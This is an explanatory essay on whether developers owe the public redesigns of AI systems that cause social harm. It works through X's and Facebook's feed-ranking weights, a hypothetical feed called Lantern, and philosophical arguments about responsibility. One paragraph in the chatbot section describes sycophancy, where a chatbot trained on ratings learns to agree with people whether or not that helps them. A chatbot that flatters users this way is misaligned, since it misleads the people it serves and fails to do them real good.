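# Developer obligations to redesign deployed AI systems that cause social harm

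## What it means to redesign a system that has learned its behaviour

Social media feeds, advertising systems and chatbots are learned systems, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by hand. Such a system can harm society even when it works as its makers intended. For example, a feed that shows people whatever they are most likely to react to may spread hostility between political camps. The company can respond by adding something around the system, such as a filter or a warning, or by changing the system itself. People disagree about whether a company ever owes the public a change to the system itself, and it is hard to follow that disagreement without knowing roughly what can be changed.

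Most of the disputes since 2018 have concerned recommender systems, which select and order the items each user sees. Chatbots came into them later.

### One post on its way through a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, first in 2023 and then in several later versions. Suppose someone writes a post insulting the supporters of a rival party, and an hour later a stranger opens the app.

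In the 2025 version of the code, the system first collects about 1,700 candidate posts, partly from accounts the viewer follows and partly from strangers, whom it finds through models of users' interests (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X*). Fixed rules then remove duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen and anything older than 48 hours, but they don't remove the insult.

Next, a model estimates how likely the viewer is to react to the post in different ways. In the version that X (2026) described in May, the model is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. It learned from users' past behaviour to predict fifteen actions, from liking and replying to blocking the author. If insults draw replies, the model will have learned that pattern from the data, without anyone at X having to specify it.

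The system then turns these predictions into a single number:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The ranking weights set how much each predicted reaction counts. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the main weights that X published in August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. Hutchinson describes them as points per action, which is slightly misleading because the weights multiply predictions, so X scores a post before the viewer does anything.

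Small changes in a weight can reverse a ranking. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that a reply counted 13.5 in the 2023 version. Likes and reposts had the same weights as in 2026. The table compares the insult with a photograph of a garden. The probabilities are invented, the reply weight of 0.5 is hypothetical, and the sums leave out all other reactions.

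| Post | Like | Reply | Repost | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5 | Score, reply weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden photograph | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.245 | 0.16 | 0.115 |
| Insult | 6% | 6% | 3% | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The viewer is more than three times as likely to like the garden post, yet the insult ranks first unless the reply weight is very low. Negative weights can also change the order by lowering a post's score. Mick, who reads each release of the public code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a predicted tap on "not interested" had a weight of −43.2 in August. A 1% chance of that tap would lower the insult's score by 0.43, enough to stop it from ranking first.

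X's last ranking rules lower the scores of further posts by an author who already appears in the feed and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. A final filter removes spam and gore, and the system inserts advertisements.

Li and Gao make a useful distinction between the predictions and the weights. The predictions can be right or wrong. The weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth, and the platform can easily change them. Companies often do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, on the 2023 release, describes frequent adjustment as normal, and by Mick's count the "not interested" weight changed four times between August and early December 2026.

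A system's objective is the quantity that a developer trains or sets it to maximise. For most recommenders this is some form of engagement, measured by reactions such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a survey whose contributors include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, defines engagement as behaviour that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Engagement is therefore a proxy for what the developer cares about, and the two can diverge. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a study of this divergence among 715 X users by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues. They asked each user about personal values, then compared the posts in the user's "For You" feed with those in the feed of followed accounts. Posts that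 clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified than posts that matched them. The researchers' explanation is that people often react to what angers them and the system treats the reaction as interest.

The division between what a developer writes and what a model learns also changes over time. In 2023, X's code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which users can buy, by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. An engineer could have quickly deleted that rule. Bekavac and Mayer found that by 2025 these boosts had been removed or no longer ran. But the ranking model still used the checkmark as an input, so any advantage or disadvantage it gave authors now depended on learned weights that were not in the release.

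### The same question for a chatbot

A chatbot's developer first trains a large model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. This makes the model fluent and gives it a great deal of knowledge, but does not yet make it an assistant. In further training, people write sample answers or compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Often a second model learns to predict those choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well with it. Developers also use ratings from other AI models, user reactions, and tasks with answers that a computer can check.

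After training, written instructions supplied with every conversation set the chatbot's role, its tone and the topics to avoid. Filters may check the user's message, the reply or both.

Ratings shape a chatbot roughly as clicks shape a feed, and they too are a proxy. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training will tend to produce a chatbot that agrees with people whether or not that does them any good. Researchers call this sycophancy. Unlike a feed, a chatbot usually has no list of weights where someone could lower flattery from 5 to 1. The developer has to retrain the model or write an instruction that may not work.

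### From patch to withdrawal

A developer can intervene at every one of these stages:

| Stage | A possible change | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Feed: candidates | Exclude low-quality groups or sources | Patch |
| Feed: predictions | Train the model on survey answers as well as clicks | Redesign |
| Feed: score | Change the weights or the formula | Redesign |
| Feed: final rules | Filter out gore, limit repeated authors | Patch |
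| Chatbot: pretraining | Choose different text and train a new model | Redesign |
| Chatbot: further training | Change what earns a good rating | Redesign |
| Chatbot: instructions and filters | Forbid a topic, block some replies | Patch |
| Either, as a whole | Take a version or the product out of use | Withdrawal |

A patch is a filter, warning, setting or limit that a company adds around a system without changing the system's objective. Even a large change can be a patch. *Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, names infinite scroll and autoplay as features that can encourage excessive engagement. If a company removed them, users would notice at once and some might well be better off, but the ranking would still maximise whatever it maximised before.

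Patches also tend to have limited reach. A filter acts on one item at a time, so it suits harms contained in a single item, such as a violent video. A setting helps only those who find it, and Stray and colleagues report that most people never use a recommender's controls. They also cite an experiment in which users were more satisfied with a system that offered controls, even though the controls had random effects. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a setting has changed anything.

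A redesign is a change to the objective, the training signal, the ranking weights or the model. Changing the weights is the easiest of these. To test whether it would be enough, Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm in a simulation, calibrated it on posts about the 2024 American election, and measured how much exposure went to posts that linked to unreliable sites. Different weights did little to close the gap between unreliable and reliable sources, and some widened it. A different formula did help. It lets a post keep its full score only if the model predicts enough replies and quotes, which Li and Gao take as signs of thought because they take more effort than a like. That assumption may not hold, since people also reply to insults, and a simulation cannot show how real users would adapt. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that changing the weights is always enough.

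Deeper redesigns add something new for the system to maximise. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label the human values that each post expresses, then ranks posts according to the weight given to each value. Users can set these weights, or the system can learn them. Stray and colleagues consider a news service that wants more political diversity. Raters judge whether a list of articles offers constructive contributions from several perspectives. A model learns to predict their judgements, and the ranking takes its predictions into account. The company then runs an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of the product and compares the results. If engagement drops, staff have to negotiate over whether the gain in diversity is worth the loss.

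That example shows why a redesign is harder to specify than a patch. A filter needs only a description of what to leave out, but a ranking system must maximise something. Stray and colleagues therefore argue that it may be impossible to build one that avoids the bad without also defining the good. Demanding that a feed stop maximising engagement doesn't specify what it should do instead.

The most drastic option is withdrawal, in which the developer takes a feature, a version or the whole system out of use. A rollback is a mild form of withdrawal, in which the developer replaces the version that caused trouble with an earlier one.

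When critics call for a change to a system's "core logic", the phrase fits the objective, the training signal, the weights and the formula that combines them, and the trained model, but not filters, warnings, settings or a chatbot's written instructions. Withdrawing a system takes its core logic out of use but does not necessarily repair it. A redesign can take less work than a patch. Changing the weight given to replies may take an afternoon, while building a good filter may take a year.

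A few measures are hard to classify as either a patch or a redesign. Mick describes labels that X has prepared for posts that fish for replies, though he could not confirm that they already affect the ranking. Such a label would set the reply weight to zero for the labelled posts, which makes it a small redesign even though it looks like a spam filter. A chronological feed is a patch when it is an option in a menu, but making it the default for everyone would replace the objective for most users.

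### Harm that builds up

Social harm is harm to a group or to shared institutions that builds up over many uses, each of which may look harmless. Affective polarisation, the dislike people feel for supporters of the other political side, could grow through thousands of posts that no moderator would remove. Compulsive use can spread through a whole age group as each person keeps watching one more video. If an advertising system shows housing advertisements less often to one ethnic group than to another, the people who miss out will probably never know. How far recommenders cause such harms is a separate question. In 2022, Stray and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether they increase polarisation, and noted that polarisation began rising in the United States decades before social media.

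Injury to one user differs from social harm. If a chatbot tells a man the wrong dose of a medicine and he falls ill, one answer has led fairly directly to one person's injury. An injury does not become social harm just because it builds up slowly. Stray and colleagues mention diet videos, which are unobjectionable one by one but may be dangerous as an endless stream for a person with an eating disorder. The damage accumulates, but it falls on that person. It becomes social when the same design does this across a group, so a single feature can cause both individual injury and social harm.

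Misuse by a third party also differs from social harm in that it requires someone with a bad purpose. When a fraudster gets a chatbot to write scam letters, blocking the fraudster can prevent much of the harm. Social harm can occur without such a person. The distinction is less clear when people adapt to a ranking system. A politician who writes angrier posts because they spread further is hardly misusing the feed. The people harmed may not even be users. Stray and colleagues give the example of a recommender that sends crowds to a formerly obscure place, harming people who may never have opened the app.

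### Who can reach the core

The developer is the company that trains a system and sets its objective. The operator runs the system in a service for other people, and the user is the person using that service. On X or Facebook, the developer and the operator are the same company. With chatbots, they are often separate. For example, a bank may rent a model from an AI company, write instructions for it and offer it to customers. The bank can add a filter, reword the instructions or drop the model. It may also be able to train the model a little further on its own examples, if the developer allows it. It cannot redo the pretraining or the ratings that shaped the model.

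Users can do less, though they can mute, block, complain or leave. Their clicks become training data, so in a sense they helped shape the feed, but they never chose to have the system maximise those clicks. Demands for redesign go to developers because nobody else has the means to make most of the changes in the table above.

Developers also know far more than anyone else about what their systems reward. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in X's 2025 code release where the running code depended on something X had left out. All 30 ranking weights in the release were set to zero because X set the real values elsewhere. Even after reading all of the 2025 code, an outsider could not have told whether the feed gave more weight to a like or a reply. X has since published weights.

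## When a developer owes a redesign: the moral arguments

The fact that only the developer can change a system's core does not mean that it ought to. The case for such a duty needs at least four premises:

1. The system contributes to a social harm.
2. The developer knows this, or should know it.
3. The developer has control over the system that no one else has.
4. A different design would reduce the harm at a cost in proportion to it.

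If all four premises hold, the developer owes the public the redesign. This conclusion relies on an everyday principle that people who knowingly contribute to a harm, and who alone can reduce it without unreasonable sacrifice, ought to do so. Much of the philosophy relevant to the premises is about other subjects, such as pollution, sweatshops and lifts, so we should check how far it applies to AI systems.

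To test the premises, suppose a company runs a feed called Lantern for 40 million people in one country and gives heavy weight to predicted replies when ranking posts. In a year-long A/B test, it lowers that weight for some users. By the end, those users rate supporters of the rival party 2 points warmer on a 0-to-100 scale than users who kept the old ranking, and they spend 3% less time in the app. A filter that hides open insults, tested the same way, raises that rating by only 0.3 points. These figures are invented for illustration, and how real feeds affect polarisation is a question for experiments.

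### Many hands and tiny contributions

Politicians and ordinary users, not Lantern's developer, wrote the insults. Other users replied, and hundreds of employees chose the data, built the models and approved the weights. When so many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the problem of many hands. His test for causal responsibility is nevertheless undemanding, since an act is normally a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. An act that meets this test is one cause among many, and singling it out as an important one requires a further reason, such as a neglected duty.

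Lantern's experiment meets this test directly, since the two groups differed only in how the company ranked their posts. It doesn't measure how much of the country's hostility comes from Lantern, but the argument doesn't depend on that figure. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejects dividing responsibility into shares, as a company might if it said that feeds cause a tenth of the problem and it therefore owes a tenth of the remedy. In his example, five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. If each takes credit for five lives, the fifth person seems justified in staying with the group instead of leaving to save someone else, which is plainly wrong. Parfit instead asks what difference an act makes compared with the other things the person could have done.

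A single ranking decision makes almost no difference. Suppose each insult lowers a reader's warmth by a thousandth of a point, and a reader sees 2,000 insults in a year. Nobody could notice the effect of one insult, but together they account for the 2 points. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) adapts a case of Parfit's in which a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. Each switch raises the current too little for the victim to feel, but together they cause tremendous pain. If only felt pain matters, each person can apparently say that flipping the switch did no harm.

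This is mainly a puzzle about people who each control one switch. It arises for a user who replies to an insult, but hardly for Lantern's developer, which sets the reply weight for all 40 million users and so controls every switch.

The puzzle returns if a country has many small feeds, none of which has a noticeable effect alone. In 1984 Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. But in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he admitted that "the mistake was mine" and denied that moral reasoning ever needs to appeal to what people do together. Vance (2025) defends the appeal to groups and quotes Parfit's 1988 remark that polluters might usefully remind themselves that they belong to a group that does great harm.

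Kagan tries to assess each act without appealing to groups. He argues that in many cases most acts change nothing, but one triggers a large change. If a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, only every 25th purchase brings in another crate. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more birds to suffer, so the expected harm is one bird's suffering. More generally, if n such acts together do harm B and good g, each act has an expected value of (g − B)/n, which is negative whenever the harm is greater than the good.

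The switches are a harder case because no single one seems to trigger anything. Kagan thinks a threshold must exist there too, while critics reply that a harm can grow without any step the victim could notice. The dispute probably matters less for polarisation than for pain. Pain that nobody feels is arguably not pain, but hostility also does damage through people's decisions, such as refusing to accept an election result, and those decisions can have triggers. Shrader-Frechette (1987) prefers to use probabilistic risk assessment for supposedly imperceptible harms. The developer of a small feed would then ask how much its ranking raises the probability of harm, even if it could never trace a particular harm to itself.

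### What no one foresaw

A developer may answer that it never told the model to favour insults and could not have known that the model would learn to. Matthias makes a general version of this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts. But a machine that keeps learning in use changes in ways its maker cannot predict. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing the executive to miss a meeting at great expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this, so Matthias concludes that holding the manufacturer responsible would be unjust.

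Matthias concludes that statistics can't fill the responsibility gap, because knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not settle who should answer for the stranded executive. That may be right about the executive, but social harm is itself a statistical pattern. Lantern's developer needs to know that its ranking lowers average warmth, which an A/B test can measure, but it does not need to predict which reader will come to despise which neighbour. The gap is therefore widest for single accidents and much narrower for harms that build up over millions of uses. It also narrows with time, because a developer that did not foresee an effect at launch can still discover it a year later.

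Another common defence is that all software has faults. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that people treat "bugs" as natural hazards for which no one is to blame. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), she, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues apply the warning to machine learning. They find the defence more plausible there, because even a good model makes some errors. But they add that what counts as an inevitable error changes as tools improve, so an error once excused as bad luck can later count as negligence. Lantern's developer can't really use this defence, because a model that correctly predicts that insults will draw replies is working as intended.

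A developer's duty to redesign covers harms it should know about as well as those it knows about. If only actual knowledge created a duty, a company could avoid the duty by not testing for harm. Thompson argues that ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen it, provided that mistakes of that kind were probable, as when managers put workers under strong pressure to finish a job quickly. By the same standard, a developer whose system rewards posts for attracting replies ought to check what kinds of posts attract them.

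### Control and its price

Lantern's developer has control that no one else has, but a company's control may be divided among many employees. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which no one is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Lantern looks more like fragmentation, because one team chose what the model predicts, another set the weights, and executives decided how to judge success.

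Thompson argues that even after each individual is assigned a fair share of blame, the total often falls short of the damage. He therefore turns to people who had the knowledge and power to change a defective structure and failed to do so, and argues that they may bear responsibility even for very large harms. He wants organisations to name people whose job is to watch for such defects. These people should be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best information usually comes from insiders. Thompson writes about the structure of organisations such as oil companies and intelligence services, so applying his argument to a ranking formula stretches it. The stretch seems reasonable, since a formula is also a lasting arrangement that keeps producing results until someone changes it.

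Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, starts from harms that nobody can trace to particular acts. Her example is the clothing industry, in which the American retailer J.C. Penney alone has more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. The liability model, as she calls it, assigns responsibility to a guilty party who departed from normal, acceptable conduct. Her social connection model also assigns responsibility to people who followed the normal rules, if doing so helped sustain an unjust process. Its purpose is more to change the process than to punish anyone for the past.

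This suits feeds because ranking by engagement has long been normal practice in the industry. But the model also makes users, advertisers and politicians responsible, so it needs a way to divide responsibility. Young considers power to influence the process an important factor, and *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* lists privilege, interest and collective ability as other factors in her theory. Lantern's developer has far more power than any user, and it earns money from the ranking. The same paper argues that taking part in a process is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. Even if this is right, the argument for redesign loses little, since premise 3 requires control and not just participation. Young also thinks that people can discharge this kind of responsibility only by acting together, whereas Lantern's developer could change the reply weight by itself.

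A developer's control also changes over time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that makers can easily change a new technology but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. After ten years, publishers will have hired staff to suit Lantern's ranking and politicians will have learned what kinds of posts spread. A redesign would disrupt their work, but it would be strange if a developer could weaken its duty by waiting for more people to depend on its system. It is more sensible to conclude that the duty starts earlier, and that it includes testing the system while it is easy to change and keeping it that way.

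Even a developer with full control has no duty to do what it cannot do. Kagan notes that when we condemn a factory owner for poisoning a stream, we assume that there was a safer way to dispose of the waste. Premise 4 makes this assumption explicit, but it also has to include a comparison with patches. Lantern's filter gains 0.3 points and the new weight gains 2, so the case for redesign is fairly good. If the filter gained 1.9, the developer would still have a duty to reduce the harm, but probably not to redesign the system. Payment is a poor substitute for a patch or a redesign, because nobody could identify the people to compensate and the harm would continue.

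A developer should compare the cost of a redesign, C, with its expected benefit, p × r × H, where p is the probability that the ranking causes the harm, r is the share of the harm that the redesign would remove, and H is the size of the harm. Political hostility and advertising revenue have no common unit, so the comparison remains a matter of judgement, as it does when American courts compare alternative designs of a product. The formula still helps a little by showing that doubt about whether the ranking causes the harm lowers p, which weakens the case for a redesign but doesn't eliminate it.

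H can be large even when the effect on each person is small. *What Is the Point of Helping?* restates Parfit's case of 10,000 altruists who each have a pint of water for 10,000 thirsty people in a desert. One pint shared equally gives each person a drop at most, but all the pints together relieve everyone's thirst. Two points of warmth may likewise matter little to one user but a good deal to a country.

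### Objections and replies

Users can mute, unfollow or leave, but choosing among posts is not the same as choosing how they are ranked. This weakens the objection that a company treats adults like children when it overrides their clicks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a search engine, which influences what people see by ordering results, and quotes the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's description of such technologies as "active mediators". *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) argues that recommenders shape preferences as well as reflecting them. If so, a user's clicks are weak evidence in favour of the feed that helped to produce them.

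Even fully informed users can accept harm only on their own behalf, and people who never open Lantern still have to live and vote alongside people who do. The objection still gives developers a reason to ask users what they want before changing anything, and to let them reverse changes that affect only themselves.

Others object, correctly, that political disagreement is not a harm. The argument for redesign should not depend on denying this. *The Commodification of Attention, Distrust & Resentment* (Benton, 2025) draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that citizens of a free society will always disagree about how to live. Such a society can remain stable if people trust their opponents to keep to fair terms. Losing this trust is different from disagreeing, and Benton worries that ranking for engagement may destroy the trust by amplifying hateful and false content.

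But some distrust is justified. Benton accepts that marginalised people can have good reason to distrust those who threaten them, but maintains that a stable democracy needs a minimum of trust even in those cases. A warmth score cannot separate justified from unjustified distrust. If Lantern's users learn from accurate reporting that a party's leaders took bribes, their warmth towards that party may fall, and the feed will have been useful. Before treating the 2 points as a reduction in harm, the developer should check whether the new ranking also buried accurate reports or serious arguments.

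The objection that a company has no right to engineer milder politics is harder to answer. Nobody elected Lantern's developer, and if it learns how to make 40 million people feel warmer towards their opponents, it will probably also know how to make them feel colder, or warmer towards one party only. Milder politics may also suit whoever is already in power, since people with a just grievance often need others to get angry on their behalf.

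One reply is that the old ranking influences politics too, and nobody elected the people who set its reply weight. That is a fair point, but influencing politics as a side effect is different from setting out to do it. Legitimacy therefore seems to bear more on how a developer redesigns than on whether it should. Lowering the reply weight removes an influence the company had added, whereas training a model to promote friendly posts about the other party adds a new one and would require much better authority. The distinction is not perfectly sharp because, as Stray and colleagues point out, a ranking has to maximise something. A developer can strengthen its position by publishing the change, checking that it doesn't favour one party and giving outsiders a say in the target.

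The claim that rivals will take the users can be an excuse or a prediction. The excuse ("if we don't do it, someone else will") fails because, as Thompson argues, every company could point to the next one and no one would be responsible. The prediction may be correct, and if so it matters for premise 4. Suppose the redesign raises warmth by b points for each user who stays, while each user who leaves for an angrier rival becomes c points colder. The average effect is positive if the share who leave is below b/(b + c). With b = 2 and c = 4, the redesign would do more good than harm as long as fewer than a third of Lantern's users left.

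The company might go out of business before that point, and it is fair to count this as a harm. Young describes a similar problem among employers who would like to treat workers decently but fear that less scrupulous competitors will undersell them. The typical answer is a labour standard that binds them all. Similarly, a developer that cannot afford to act alone should support a common rule, and it loses that excuse once the rule exists.

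Lastly, the system does good as well as harm. People find friends, work and news on Lantern, and groups with little money can reach an audience. These benefits matter a great deal if the proposal is to close Lantern, but much less if it is to change a weight, because then the right comparison is between the old feed and the redesigned one. Only the benefits that the change would destroy count against it, and these might include some worthwhile arguments that spread because they drew many replies.

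### How much a developer owes

Redesign is one of several things that a developer might owe, and weaker evidence can support a lesser duty.

| Duty | What the developer does | When this may be enough | What calls for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Publishes what the ranking rewards and what tests found | There is a plausible suspicion of harm | Good evidence of harm that people cannot avoid just by knowing about it |
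| Offer a choice | Gives users another ranking that is easy to find | The harm falls mainly on users, who can judge it for themselves | Few people use the option, or the harm falls on others |
| Mitigate | Adds a filter, warning or limit | The harm comes from particular items or features | Most of the harm remains because the objective keeps producing it |
| Redesign | Changes the objective, training signal, weights or model | A better design exists at a proportionate cost | No available design reduces the harm enough |
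| Withdraw | Takes the feature, version or system out of use | Even the best available version does more harm than good | |

The duties are cumulative, so a developer that redesigns its feed still has to disclose what it did. They are ordered by how deeply each measure changes the system, but a developer need not follow that order, because a deep change is sometimes easy to make. If lowering a weight is quicker than building a filter, the developer should probably lower the weight first. Serious harm can also justify skipping steps, particularly if the change is easy to reverse.

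Even Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be at fault for selling a lift that learns without properly advertising its dangers, which supports a duty to disclose. The law has also tended to stay close to disclosure. Machidon observes that current rules mostly require transparency and risk assessment, and do not require structural changes to systems that maximise engagement.

Before its experiment, Lantern's developer had grounds for suspicion, so it owed the public an account of what its ranking rewarded and had a duty to investigate. The result gives it reason to offer the calmer ranking as an option. Suppose 4% of users switch. This removes only a small part of the harm, since the other 96% still see the old feed and the people who switched are perhaps those who least needed to. If the developer then finds that the new weight has not made accurate reporting harder to find and favours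 neither party, all four premises hold and it owes the redesign. A 3% loss of time in the app is small compared with the gain, especially as some users may be glad to have the time back.

Different results would change this conclusion. If the effect disappeared when the developer repeated the test, the developer would again owe only disclosure and further study. If half the users left for a rival with angrier content, it would do better to keep the filter and campaign for a rule that covered both companies. The developer would need to consider withdrawing the feed only if every version it could build still did serious harm, and it would then have to weigh that harm against the friendships, jobs and news that people would lose.

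## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the proposals to correct it

In 2018 Facebook began to face a choice much like the one Lantern's developer faced. In January it rebuilt the ranking of its main feed, then called the News Feed, around a new measure of how much people interact. Within months its researchers warned that the new ranking favoured angry and misleading posts, and over the next few years they proposed several corrections. The company adopted some for everyone and others only for certain topics or countries.

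Most of what outsiders know about the ranking change and the proposals to correct it comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked in 2021. Hagey and Horwitz described the change that September in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A group of 17 news organisations, including CNN, later obtained redacted copies of many of the documents.

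### Two reasons for the change

Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017. They had also been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped that decline. Staff feared that people might eventually leave the platform. A data scientist said in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they came to suspect that video and other professional content was part of the problem.

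In public, Facebook talked about well-being. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017), a December post, reviewed research on social media and well-being and stressed how much health and happiness depend on close relationships. In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that interacting with other people was better for users than passively watching videos. He presented the change as a sacrifice and expected it to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

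Facebook may have sincerely wanted both to improve users' well-being and to reverse a decline in comments. In an internal training video, one employee mentioned an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But the two aims conflict when a comment is hostile, because an insult helps to reverse the decline but is unlikely to improve anyone's well-being.

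### The points

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz uses internal notes to describe how staff set its values in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful to give and to receive. They also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments to estimate how many more posts people would write as a result. The values therefore reflected both what users found meaningful and what kept them posting.

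The table gives the values for early 2018 and late 2020. The 2020 values come from an internal document quoted in Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023), a report on Facebook's role in the war in northern Ethiopia.

| Interaction | First half of 2018 | Second half of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | not reported |
| "Love" reaction | 5 | 2 |
| "Angry" reaction | 5 | 0 |
| Reshare | 5 without added text, 30 with a substantial text | 1.5 |
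| Reply to an event invitation | 15 | not reported |
| Comment | 30 if substantial | 15 |

Facebook counted a comment as substantial if it had at least five "tokens", or roughly five words. Accounts of the 2018 point values differ slightly, since Hagey and Horwitz put an RSVP at 30 points. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

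Facebook ranked posts to maximize "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) and also judged the feed's success by how much MSI users produced. Hostile comments counted toward MSI, so a team whose proposal reduced them would see its own results get worse.

According to Amnesty International, an internal Facebook note from 2019 defined a meaningful social interaction as an action by one user followed by a response from another. This definition did not distinguish a friendly exchange from an insult and a furious reply. In the same series of notes, an employee complained about "arbitrary-feeling-choices of weights and thresholds".

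### A worked example

Suppose Facebook's feed ranks two posts for the same viewer. Post A announces a friend's new job, and the viewer has a 20% chance of liking it and a 1% chance of commenting. Post B attacks a politician, and the viewer has a 5% chance of liking it, a 6% chance of commenting and a 5% chance of clicking the angry reaction. These probabilities are invented. The weights are 1 for a like, 5 for a reaction and 15 for a comment, and they are also illustrative because they combine values from different years.

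A = (0.20 × 1) + (0.01 × 15) = 0.35

B = (0.05 × 1) + (0.06 × 15) + (0.05 × 5) = 1.20

| Weights | Post A | Post B | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 15, angry 5 | 0.35 | 1.20 | B |
| Comment 15, angry 0 | 0.35 | 0.95 | B |
| Comment 1, angry 5 | 0.21 | 0.36 | B |
| Comment 1, angry 0 | 0.21 | 0.11 | A |

B still ranks above A, the friend's news, when angry reactions count for nothing, because comments supply three quarters of B's score. A would lead only if a comment also counted for less than 3. A weight that low would have defeated much of the purpose of the 2018 change, which was to get people talking.

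The closeness multiplier was supposed to help posts like A. If A's interactions are between close friends and count in full, while all of B's are between strangers, B's original 1.20 falls to 0.36, almost level with A. But many political arguments are between friends, under an article that one of them has reshared from a page. Amnesty International quotes an employee who pointed out that the metric did not distinguish such an argument from a conversation about something a friend had written. A page whose articles caused arguments between friends could therefore benefit from the multiplier.

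The ranking also included a prediction that staff called downstream MSI. It raised a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Suppose the viewer has a 4% chance of resharing post B, and each reshare leads on average to three comments further down the chain. At 15 points per comment, that adds 0.04 × 3 × 15 = 1.8 points, more than the rest of B's score. Facebook's real calculation was surely more complicated. This part of the formula worried staff because it could show someone a post because of how strangers would later react to it.

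### What staff, publishers and parties reported

By Facebook's own measures, the change was fairly successful. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Metz cites a November 2019 note that lists time spent looking at the feed among the gains. The two accounts may differ because they use different measures or periods.

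The company could also reduce its reliance on MSI country by country, and did so within months of launch. In April 2018 it found that the metric was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more recommended video.

Warnings about harm began early. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, quotes a staff member who asked whether counting a reaction as five likes would make the feed more controversial. When data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had dropped. But Amnesty International cites a memo which reported that users thought better of what they saw because links reshared by friends had replaced links posted by pages.

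In a November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a researcher reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same pattern held for 13 other publishers and sites. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments caused the clicks, since a post about a scandal might attract both. Still, it gave publishers a commercial reason to provoke people. Other staff found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, and in 2019 data scientists found that they were also unusually common among posts that drew angry reactions.

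That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, had complained to Facebook that a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while news videos and articles about animals struggled. His staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, but his complaint is more credible because it was about a kind of post that did well for him. Facebook's data scientists took him seriously and wrote that the company's approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

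Political parties made similar complaints. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with several European parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had increased the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement and that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. Some parties said they had shifted their policy positions to suit the algorithm. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These were the parties' own accounts, and a party accused of nastiness has a motive to blame Facebook. Spain's bitter conflict over Catalan independence may also have made campaigning there more negative. Still, the complaints show that Facebook had heard specific complaints from several countries that its ranking was changing what politicians wrote.

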